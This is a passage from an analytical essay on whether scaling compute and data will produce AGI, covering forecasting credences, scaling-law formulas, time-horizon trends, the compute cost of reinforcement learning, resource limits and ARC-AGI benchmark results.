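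Dates have the same problem. Benson-Tilsen assumes that an uninformed person should spread their probability widely over years. But a person could be equally uninformed about how much compute AGI needs. Suppose they think it could need anywhere from the amount used in 2025 to a trillion times as much, and they spread their probability evenly over those twelve powers of ten. A 568-fold increase by mid-2030 would cover about 2.75 of the twelve, so they should give AGI by then a probability of 23 percent. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the next hundred years would give the same five years 5 percent.

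According to Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Carl Shulman has argued along the first of these lines. Shulman thinks the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because developers are moving through the possible amounts of compute much faster than in the past. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument holds only if developers are scaling up every input that AGI needs, and that the supply of original thinking about intelligence is growing much more slowly than the supply of chips. This is the right kind of reply because it gives a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the possibilities, which the principle of indifference can't do.

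People can give a probability of 50 percent because they are undecided, even if it doesn't match what they expect. Demski himself did this in 2016, when he privately put the chance that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) was the right approach to AGI at 50 percent. He also expected that if deep learning was the right approach, the first AGI would be based on language. But when language models began to succeed, he was surprised and confused, and he concluded that his real probability had been much lower.

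### High numbers and stable numbers

"Nobody is entitled to be confident above fifty percent" can also mean that nobody should hold such a number firmly. Philosophers call a credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) resilient if new evidence would hardly move it. Resilience has little to do with how high the number is. If someone has tossed a coin ten thousand times and half the tosses came up heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50 percent, and ten heads in a row would barely change that. You might also say 50 percent for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, if you have no idea which way it is biased. But if you started out treating every degree of bias as equally likely, ten heads in a row should take you to 11/12, or about 92 percent.

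Nearly all credences about scaling resemble the one about the bent coin. Demski admitted that his median date for superintelligence depended on whom he had been talking to. It was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. In 2026 a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that his probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 had recently risen from around 15 percent to a bit below 30. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

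So a sceptic who says that a *resilient* credence above 50 percent is unjustified has a strong case. But that doesn't mean an unstable 70 percent should come down to 50. Someone who is at 70 percent and expects to learn a lot might reach 90 or fall to 50, and if those are equally likely, 70 is the right number for now. If they expected to end up lower on average, they should already have lowered their credence. Likewise, an unstable 20 percent doesn't need to move up to 50.

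Doubt about one's own reasoning is different, because it moves the probability towards what one would believe without that reasoning, which could be almost anything. Benson-Tilsen made this kind of adjustment when he put the chance of AGI in the near term at 3 to 10 percent. He said the figure would have been lower if he hadn't allowed for his model being wrong.

Much of the argument in the comments came from mixing up these two meanings of confidence. One sceptic took "high confidence" to mean at least 75 percent, and Demski pointed out that none of his own figures (60, 50 and 30 percent) would then qualify. On reflection, the sceptic preferred "high credence" for figures like those. The sceptic explained that if you know your lottery ticket has one of the three numbers that could still win, your credence that it will win is far higher than usual, but you would hardly say you were confident.

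### Giving a range instead of a number

Some philosophers think a single number can't properly express ignorance, even with caveats. They prefer imprecise credences, which represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 30 to 70 percent. On one interpretation, someone with this range would pay anything under 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if scaling turns out to be enough, and would sell the ticket for anything over 70 cents. Between those prices, their opinion favours neither buying nor selling.

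Using a range of probabilities is helpful in the dispute about fifty percent because the sceptic and the optimist can both be right. The sceptic can say that the evidence doesn't justify a range entirely above 50 percent, and the optimist can say that it doesn't justify one entirely below 50 percent either. Neither has to treat ignorance as a probability of exactly 50 percent.

The main objection to giving a range of probabilities is that ranges guide decisions poorly. The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection with a pair of bets, adapted here to scaling. The first pays $15 if scaling is enough and costs $10 if it isn't. The second pays $15 if scaling isn't enough and costs $10 if it is. At 30 percent the first bet loses $2.50 on average, and at 70 percent it gains $7.50, so a person whose range runs from 30 to 70 percent may turn it down. They may turn down the second for the same reason.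 But anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. It seems irrational to refuse both when they are offered one after the other and the person knows both are coming. Defenders of ranges can answer that the person should choose a plan for the pair, but they then need a rule that makes the choice about one bet depend on the other, even though neither bet changes the evidence about scaling.

A range of probabilities can also fail to respond to evidence. The usual method is to update every probability in the range separately. If some evidence is three times as likely when scaling is enough as when it isn't, a range of 30 to 70 percent becomes 56 to 88 percent. But a range of 0 to 100 percent, which looks like the most honest way to express total ignorance, stays the same whatever the evidence. A useful range therefore has to leave out the extremes, and anyone who uses one has to defend its two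 ends in much the same way as they would defend a single number.

For most purposes, it seems best to give other people a range, to show how unsure one is, and to make decisions using a single number inside it. For example, a funder dividing a budget between scaling and new ideas has to choose one split, and a range alone doesn't determine which.

### What evidence would justify a number above or below fifty

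A probability well above fifty percent needs evidence that would be much less likely if a fundamental advance were necessary. Benson-Tilsen says that before predicting AGI within a few years, he would want to have seen a proof of concept for its core elements. The same standard, without the date, suits direct sufficiency. A model that formed useful new concepts for itself, even fairly simple ones, and did so more often as developers enlarged it, would be such evidence. So would routine engineering removing a weakness that critics had named in advance, especially if this happened several times with unrelated weaknesses, which would make Bagiński's hidden common cause less likely. Nobody has the best evidence, which would be an understanding of intelligence good enough to calculate what a larger model will be able to do, as engineers calculate the load a bridge will carry.

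A probability well below fifty percent is justified only if models have a weakness that persists when developers make them much larger and train them specifically to overcome it. The case would be stronger if several weaknesses came from one feature of how models are built and trained, or if models kept succeeding on tasks with plentiful training data and failing on tasks just beyond that data. Failures that nobody has seriously tried to fix are much weaker evidence. In 2025, commenters on the debate disagreed about whether laboratories had yet trained models properly on games and other long tasks, so they also disagreed about what poor results on those tasks meant.

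One of those commenters said in advance what would change their mind. They thought language models were very bad at agency, meaning pursuing a goal through many steps, and cited Anthropic's Claude running a vending machine business worse than a high-school student would. The commenter said they would put the probability of short timelines at 75 percent or more if models became competent agents. When pressed to be specific, they agreed that models would have to manage realistic software tasks that take a person more than 8 to 16 hours.

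By 2026 Redwood Research's forecaster was reporting that AI systems could often complete massive software tasks when the results were easy to check. But *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The test didn't specify whether a task with an easily checked result counts as realistic, and the answer determines whether the commenter should now be at 75 percent.

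## Estimating what more compute and data would buy

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a language model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) to its compute, size or data. Most technology forecasters lack such formulas for how much a product improves as developers put more into it. Scaling laws are a natural place to start estimating direct sufficiency, although nobody knows what loss transformative AI would require.

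### Two formulas and a worked example

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When neither model size nor data was holding a model back, its loss fell smoothly as compute grew, according to the formula

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute (divided optimally between model size and data), and C₀ is a constant that sets the height of the curve. The exponent, 0.050, sets how fast the loss falls. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, a reduction of about 3.4 percent. Similar formulas for parameters and data have exponents of 0.076 and 0.095, so doubling either one also lowers the loss by only a few percent, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

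To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the compute by k, where k^0.05 = 2. So k is 2^20, or about a million.

The formula can't hold forever, because it implies that enough compute would bring the loss down to zero. No model could achieve that, since text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Kaplan's team knew that the curve would have to flatten out somewhere but saw no sign of it. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 models:

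L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the extra loss from limited training data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss.

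Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. If the developer chooses the model size and token count that minimize loss for each budget, both terms shrink in proportion to C^−0.154, where 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90, times the compute.

The figures of a million and 90 differ so much mainly because the first is the multiple of compute needed to halve the total loss, and the second is the multiple needed to halve only the reducible part. Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.25 is reducible. Halving the reducible part lowers the total to about 1.81, a reduction of only 6 percent. Halving the total would mean reaching 0.97, which is far below the floor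 and so impossible under this formula with any amount of compute. Kaplan's formula predicts that 90 times the compute would cut the total loss by 20 percent, so it is the more optimistic of the two at this scale, even though its figure of a million looks more discouraging.

The teams also disagreed about how to use the compute. Given ten times more, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both equally. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's use of the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their recommendation, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. For two years,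 developers had been following a scaling law that led them to build models too large for their data. A forecast made with that law in 2020 would have understated what the same compute could do.

Hoffmann's own numbers needed correcting too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. In the corrected fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. But less of that loss remains, because the floor rises to 1.82, only about 0.16 below Chinchilla's loss.

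Forecasters need these curves to hold far beyond the data, where they are least reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well Hoffmann's formula predicts large runs from small ones and found that the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model because different conditions can produce different slopes. It is reasonable to expect the loss to keep falling over the next tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute, but a precise loss prediction for a model ten thousand times larger deserves much less trust.

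### From prediction error to ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave open which tasks a model could do, so the difficulty Branwen admitted remains. Loss and ability are somewhat connected. Kaplan's team found that as loss fell on the kind of text they trained on, it fell in parallel on books and Wikipedia. Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher, also scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, beating Gopher by over seven points. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor think people who call progress predictable have misunderstood this research.

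In the comments on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a reader explained why loss keeps falling even after a model has read trillions of tokens. The world contains a huge number of individually rare things, so a model that has mastered what turns up once in a hundred billion tokens can still improve on what turns up once in a trillion. On this account, a model does learn something from extra data, but it may not learn what it lacks. If scientists rarely write down the thinking behind their discoveries, a model could become much better at predicting text while learning little about how to make discoveries.

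Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including some arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. Such jumps would make forecasting very hard, because nobody could see them coming from the results of small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

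Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is correct. A model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

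This explains many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program with one bad line may not run. Researchers can also find a smooth measure afterward without having known in advance to watch it. For a forecaster, a score near zero is equally weak evidence that larger models will keep failing and that they are about to succeed.

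The length of task a model can manage could grow rapidly even if its error rate falls slowly, because small improvements add up over many steps. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it makes one on half a percent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing 138. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes.

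### Extrapolating ability directly

Many forecasters extrapolate measured ability rather than loss. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

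The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models even when no single test suits them all. According to Epoch AI's tables, GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Both measures therefore support the claim that progress has been fast and fairly regular, and neither has stalled yet.

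*The case for AGI by 2030* extrapolates the growth in AI time horizons. AI could do tasks that take people a couple of seconds in 2020 and almost an hour in 2024. If the trend continues, by 2028 it could do tasks that take several weeks. The essay suggests that such systems might meet many people's definitions of AGI.

The extrapolation produces a date only if someone chooses the horizon at which AI would count as transformative. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) after 3.4 more doublings and a working year (2,000 hours) after seven. If each doubling takes four months, those dates are mid-2027 and mid-2028. At the older rate of 196 days, they are early 2028 and late 2029. These dates are surprisingly close given how different the assumptions are. Most of the disagreement comes from people who don't think any horizon on METR's kind of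 task would be enough, because the tasks are tidy and a model that fails half of them still needs supervision. For them, the trend gives no date. The Epoch index has the same difficulty, since nobody knows whether transformative AI would score 180 or 300, or whether a system could score 300 and still lack something essential.

Both measures also plot ability against time rather than compute. The trend since 2019 reflects changes to the recipe as well as larger models, so extending it assumes that developers will keep making such changes at the same rate. The trend is evidence for direct sufficiency only insofar as those changes count as routine engineering, and it will probably slow if growth in any of the main inputs slows.

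### What reinforcement learning costs

Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning, came out that year, so the outlook depends partly on how much more of that training developers can afford. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks they can't afford much more (*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, 2025).

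Ord's estimate starts with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. They show how its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose as two kinds of compute each grew about a hundredfold. Increasing inference compute, which the model uses to answer, raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten for the same gain, so it takes 10,000 times the training compute to match 100 times the inference compute. Another OpenAI graph, covering o1 and its successor o3, fits this conclusion well, with the score rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

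Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier studies, one by Epoch AI and one by Andy Jones on board games, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many powers of ten, six instead of three, so matching one step would take about 1,000,000 times as much of it.

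Scaling up reinforcement learning has so far added little to the total compute used in training, because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning might have added 1 percent to the compute used in pretraining, and a tenfold increase for o3 would have added 10 percent. Once the two kinds of training use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. In July 2025 a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord calculates that a further millionfold increase would use five years of the world's electricity. In his original post, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from reinforcement learning while it still added little to total compute. In the version he wrote a month later, he allowed for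 "another jump or two".

The million is much less certain than it looks, because it depends exponentially on the slopes, so small errors in them change it greatly. A rise from 33 to 66 percent over a 100-fold increase in compute, taken literally, makes the training slope a little more than half the inference slope, which is enough to bring the million below 300,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original graphs, and that Ord read the slopes from only a few points. It also cites an experiment in which a better reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a common one. If the same improvement applied to OpenAI's models, a GPT-sized step would take about 1,000 times the compute instead of a million. That experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the smaller figure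 isn't a safe replacement, but outsiders have hardly measured the slope that determines whether such a step is affordable.

Some of Ord's supporting evidence is also weaker than the graphs. He found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores, which is what he would expect if GPT-5 had received ten times as much reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not disclose how much GPT-5 received, so the comparison can't confirm the slope. He also mentions that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. If that disadvantage were fixed, every gain would take more compute, but compute would still have to grow by the same multiple between one gain and the next. The slope would be shallower only if the disadvantage grew during training, which could well happen as models make longer attempts, since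 each reward then takes more compute.

A more serious objection is that Ord measures the benefit of reinforcement learning by the inference it saves, which works only for tasks the earlier model could do with enough inference. Epoch AI agrees with him that much of the benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer answers. But it adds that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, and no exchange rate between training and inference compute can capture that gain.

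Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how often reinforcement learning gives models new abilities rather than making existing ones more reliable. Nesov described a paper in which models got many attempts at each problem and succeeded if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. However, the training runs were short, at most 450 steps, and used public methods. It is hard to believe that the pretrained models of 2024 already had the abilities behind the mathematical work of 2026, but developers have also enlarged pretraining since then, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement.

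Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score on Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend, so the models of 2026 have not shown the slowdown that Ord's argument might suggest. This is evidence against the prediction of a stall right after GPT-5. It is a poor test of Ord's slope, because developers don't publish how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, pretraining, better methods or longer answers. Ord has also said that he expects appreciable slowing only from 2027.

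He also worries that abilities that depend on very long answers may stay too expensive to change the world, because developers pay for training once but pay for inference every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. Reaching 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December, at around a third of the cost. Smaller models that imitate larger ones can be brittle outside benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly for real work. Still, if the decline continues at anything like this rate, high inference costs would delay an ability's effects by a few years but rarely prevent them.

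### Money, chips and power

According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Each year, hardware has provided about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and investment has grown about 2.5-fold. Hardware could keep improving for a long time, but investment can't grow at that rate for long.

Nesov traces this through individual training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The systems of 2024 had around 100,000 newer chips and cost $4–5 billion. For 2026, he expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 even newer chips and cost $22–28 billion. It could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The computing speed of the largest system thus grows about 3.55-fold a year, and its cost about 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and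 $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but the 2030 figure implausible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Spending has kept rising since he wrote. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 percent. That covers much more than training, but it makes a $140 billion system in 2028 seem more plausible. If the total kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would pass $2 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow enormously to justify that. It is growing fast. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion. AI could in principle earn enough to pay for continued growth, but only by having economic effects that would already be a large part of the transformation being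 forecast.

Chips may become a constraint slightly earlier. A commenter on Nesov's essay estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. AI companies can take a larger share of existing capacity for a while, but further growth then depends on building new factories. Another commenter expected the shortage to start around 2028.

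Power also limits the size of a single system. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Two more years of growth at Nesov's rate would multiply compute by 12.6. Even if chips did three times as much calculation per watt by then, a single system would need about four gigawatts. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, so power is more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

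### Running out of text

The other input to Hoffmann's formula is data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the compute budget grows, because α and β are nearly equal. For Chinchilla the ratio was about 20. Nesov argues that current designs need many more tokens per parameter. Meta reported an optimum of 40 for Llama 3 with its own data, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parameters for each token, can need six times as many tokens per active parameter as ordinary models. Combining the two gives 240 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens.

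There isn't that much text. Nesov puts the unfiltered Common Crawl archive at about 240 trillion tokens, and developers reported using 36 and 40 trillion to train two models released in 2025. Developers can repeat their data, and by Nesov's account, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that using the same text about five times is almost as good as having five times as much, and that up to fifteen repetitions still help somewhat. Repetition would nearly meet the data needs of a 2026 model. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is within reach of Nesov's $140 billion system, would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated fourteen times.

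One commenter doubted that even five repetitions would help as much with today's datasets, which are far larger than those in the 2023 experiments and may already contain what amounts to repetition, such as twenty explanations of the same equation. Nesov replied that bad new text can do more harm than repeating good text, so developers might do best to repeat some parts of their data more than others.

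Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. This has already worked for programming and mathematics. The future of scaling would then depend on which tasks produce informative data of this kind. Hoffmann's formula assumes fresh text, so it can't be used to estimate how much models would improve from such data.

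### Why the yearly chance may peak before 2030

Training compute might grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Nesov expects that once investment stops growing, compute will grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

These growth rates can be used to illustrate Shulman and Demski's argument that the yearly chance of success is highest while compute is growing fast. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI if earlier increases have not. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, developers get through a little over half of a tenfold increase annually on a logarithmic scale, so the yearly chance is about 5.6 percent. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, the chance is about 1.5 percent.

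The drop in compute growth is more certain than its size. A commenter who modelled the supply of chips expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, because factories would keep expanding. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Others noted that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, making chips cheaper. Nesov answered that removing the margins entirely would save less than three years, and that if prices fell soon, even more of the growth would come before 2030.

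Better algorithms soften the drop further. If algorithms kept becoming three times as compute-efficient each year, total progress would slow from about 10.7-fold a year to 4.2-fold. However, researchers need compute to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. One commenter guessed that if companies froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. They expected a slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

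Nesov's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much scaling is left before the 2040 deadline used earlier. Two more years of fast growth from the systems of 2026, followed by twelve years at 1.4-fold a year, would multiply training compute by about 700, or a little less than three tenfold increases. With enough fresh text, this would cut the reducible loss by nearly two-thirds, according to Hoffmann's formula. To get a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040 from that growth in compute alone, a forecaster would have to give each tenfold increase about a 22 percent chance of being enough, assuming the earlier ones were not.

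## Checking which abilities may need new ideas

Three more tenfold increases in compute won't produce an ability that the recipe can't learn at any affordable size. If transformative AI requires such an ability and developers can't work around its absence, direct sufficiency is false however long the trends continue.

Critics have proposed many abilities that may need new ideas. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability) and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Most of the argument is about four abilities: learning from few examples, learning after training, learning from video and physical interaction, and coming up with new concepts.

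### A score for each ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in ten broad abilities. Each ability is worth ten points, and the tests for it are adapted from tests written for people. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests.

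| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means keeping new information from recent experience, and retrieval means finding stored knowledge quickly without making things up. Neither improved between the two models. The equal weights are a choice, and the total can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points in total but none for storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to averaging. In the extreme case of a geometric mean, GPT-5 would score zero, because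 a single zero makes the whole product zero.

The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still relied on the 2025 results.

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, later worked with Hiscott to sort the gaps by how hard they would be to close. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) distinguishes gaps that need ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" about as large as the first reasoning models, or paradigm shifts as large as the pretrained transformer. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later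 wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

This supports direct sufficiency only if a breakthrough as big as reasoning models counts as routine. In that case, Khoja expects scaling and engineering to reach AGI as he defines it. Otherwise, he expects at least one fundamental advance. A system could also score above 95 without transforming anything, since the tests measure what one educated person can do, not effects on the economy.

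### Learning from few examples

People can often learn a rule or skill from a few examples. Training a model takes many more, because developers let each example change the weights only slightly. Larger changes would let one example overwrite what the model learned from others.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from late 2025, estimates the difference for the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned the game by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay assumes, very generously, that a human professional plays every waking hour from birth to age 35, which comes to 23 years of practice. Even on that assumption, AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much.

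That comparison is fair for AlphaStar, which started almost from nothing, but it is less relevant to a language model. A developer pretrains a language model once, so the comparison for a new task should count only the further examples the model needs. A few in the prompt are sometimes enough. Prompting is the main workaround for slow training, but it fails if the model can only recognise patterns it has already practised.

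The same essay explains that this would matter because many skills leave almost no data to train on. Therapists rarely record their sessions, negotiators make deals in private, and there may be no videos of a factory worker using an obscure tool. A model would have to learn these skills from very little data, as people do. The essay concludes that the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 is well below one in a thousand, which leaves almost no room for the argument to be wrong.

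### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, built from ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorised knowledge should help very little.

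For years, scaling barely raised the scores. GPT-3 got 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger effort, got 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more compute per puzzle. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98 percent at $0.52 a puzzle, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

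ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the earlier version's format but used rules that interact, and o3 scored about 3 percent. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited the poor results as part of its case. That part of the case held for about a year, until Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 percent in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to learn what each action does and what counts as winning by trial and error. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model does well only if it completes levels without using many more actions than the baseline, so the score measures how much experience it needs.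 The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent in ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress the history when it gets long.

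The adapter mattered more than how much the model reasoned at each step. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best score on the Standard harness. The adapter run that reached 99.9 percent was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness. Astra could evidently work out the rules of these games, but on the Standard harness it lost track of much of what it had worked out.

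The Next Web also corrected a widespread comparison, which it had repeated itself, of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its history tripled its score.

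For direct sufficiency, the adapter score is more relevant than the Standard harness score, because developers are free to use any memory tools they can build. ARC Prize treats the Standard scores as the fair comparison between companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on that harness. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* disputes the claim, often made by optimists, that models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only need better scaffolding. Todd argues that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that building the scaffolding is a large part of the work anyway. On ARC-AGI-3, however, scaffolding was most of what was missing, and OpenAI built it within months.

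Astra's efficiency is the result that most challenges the view that models can't learn from little experience. On the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but it found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

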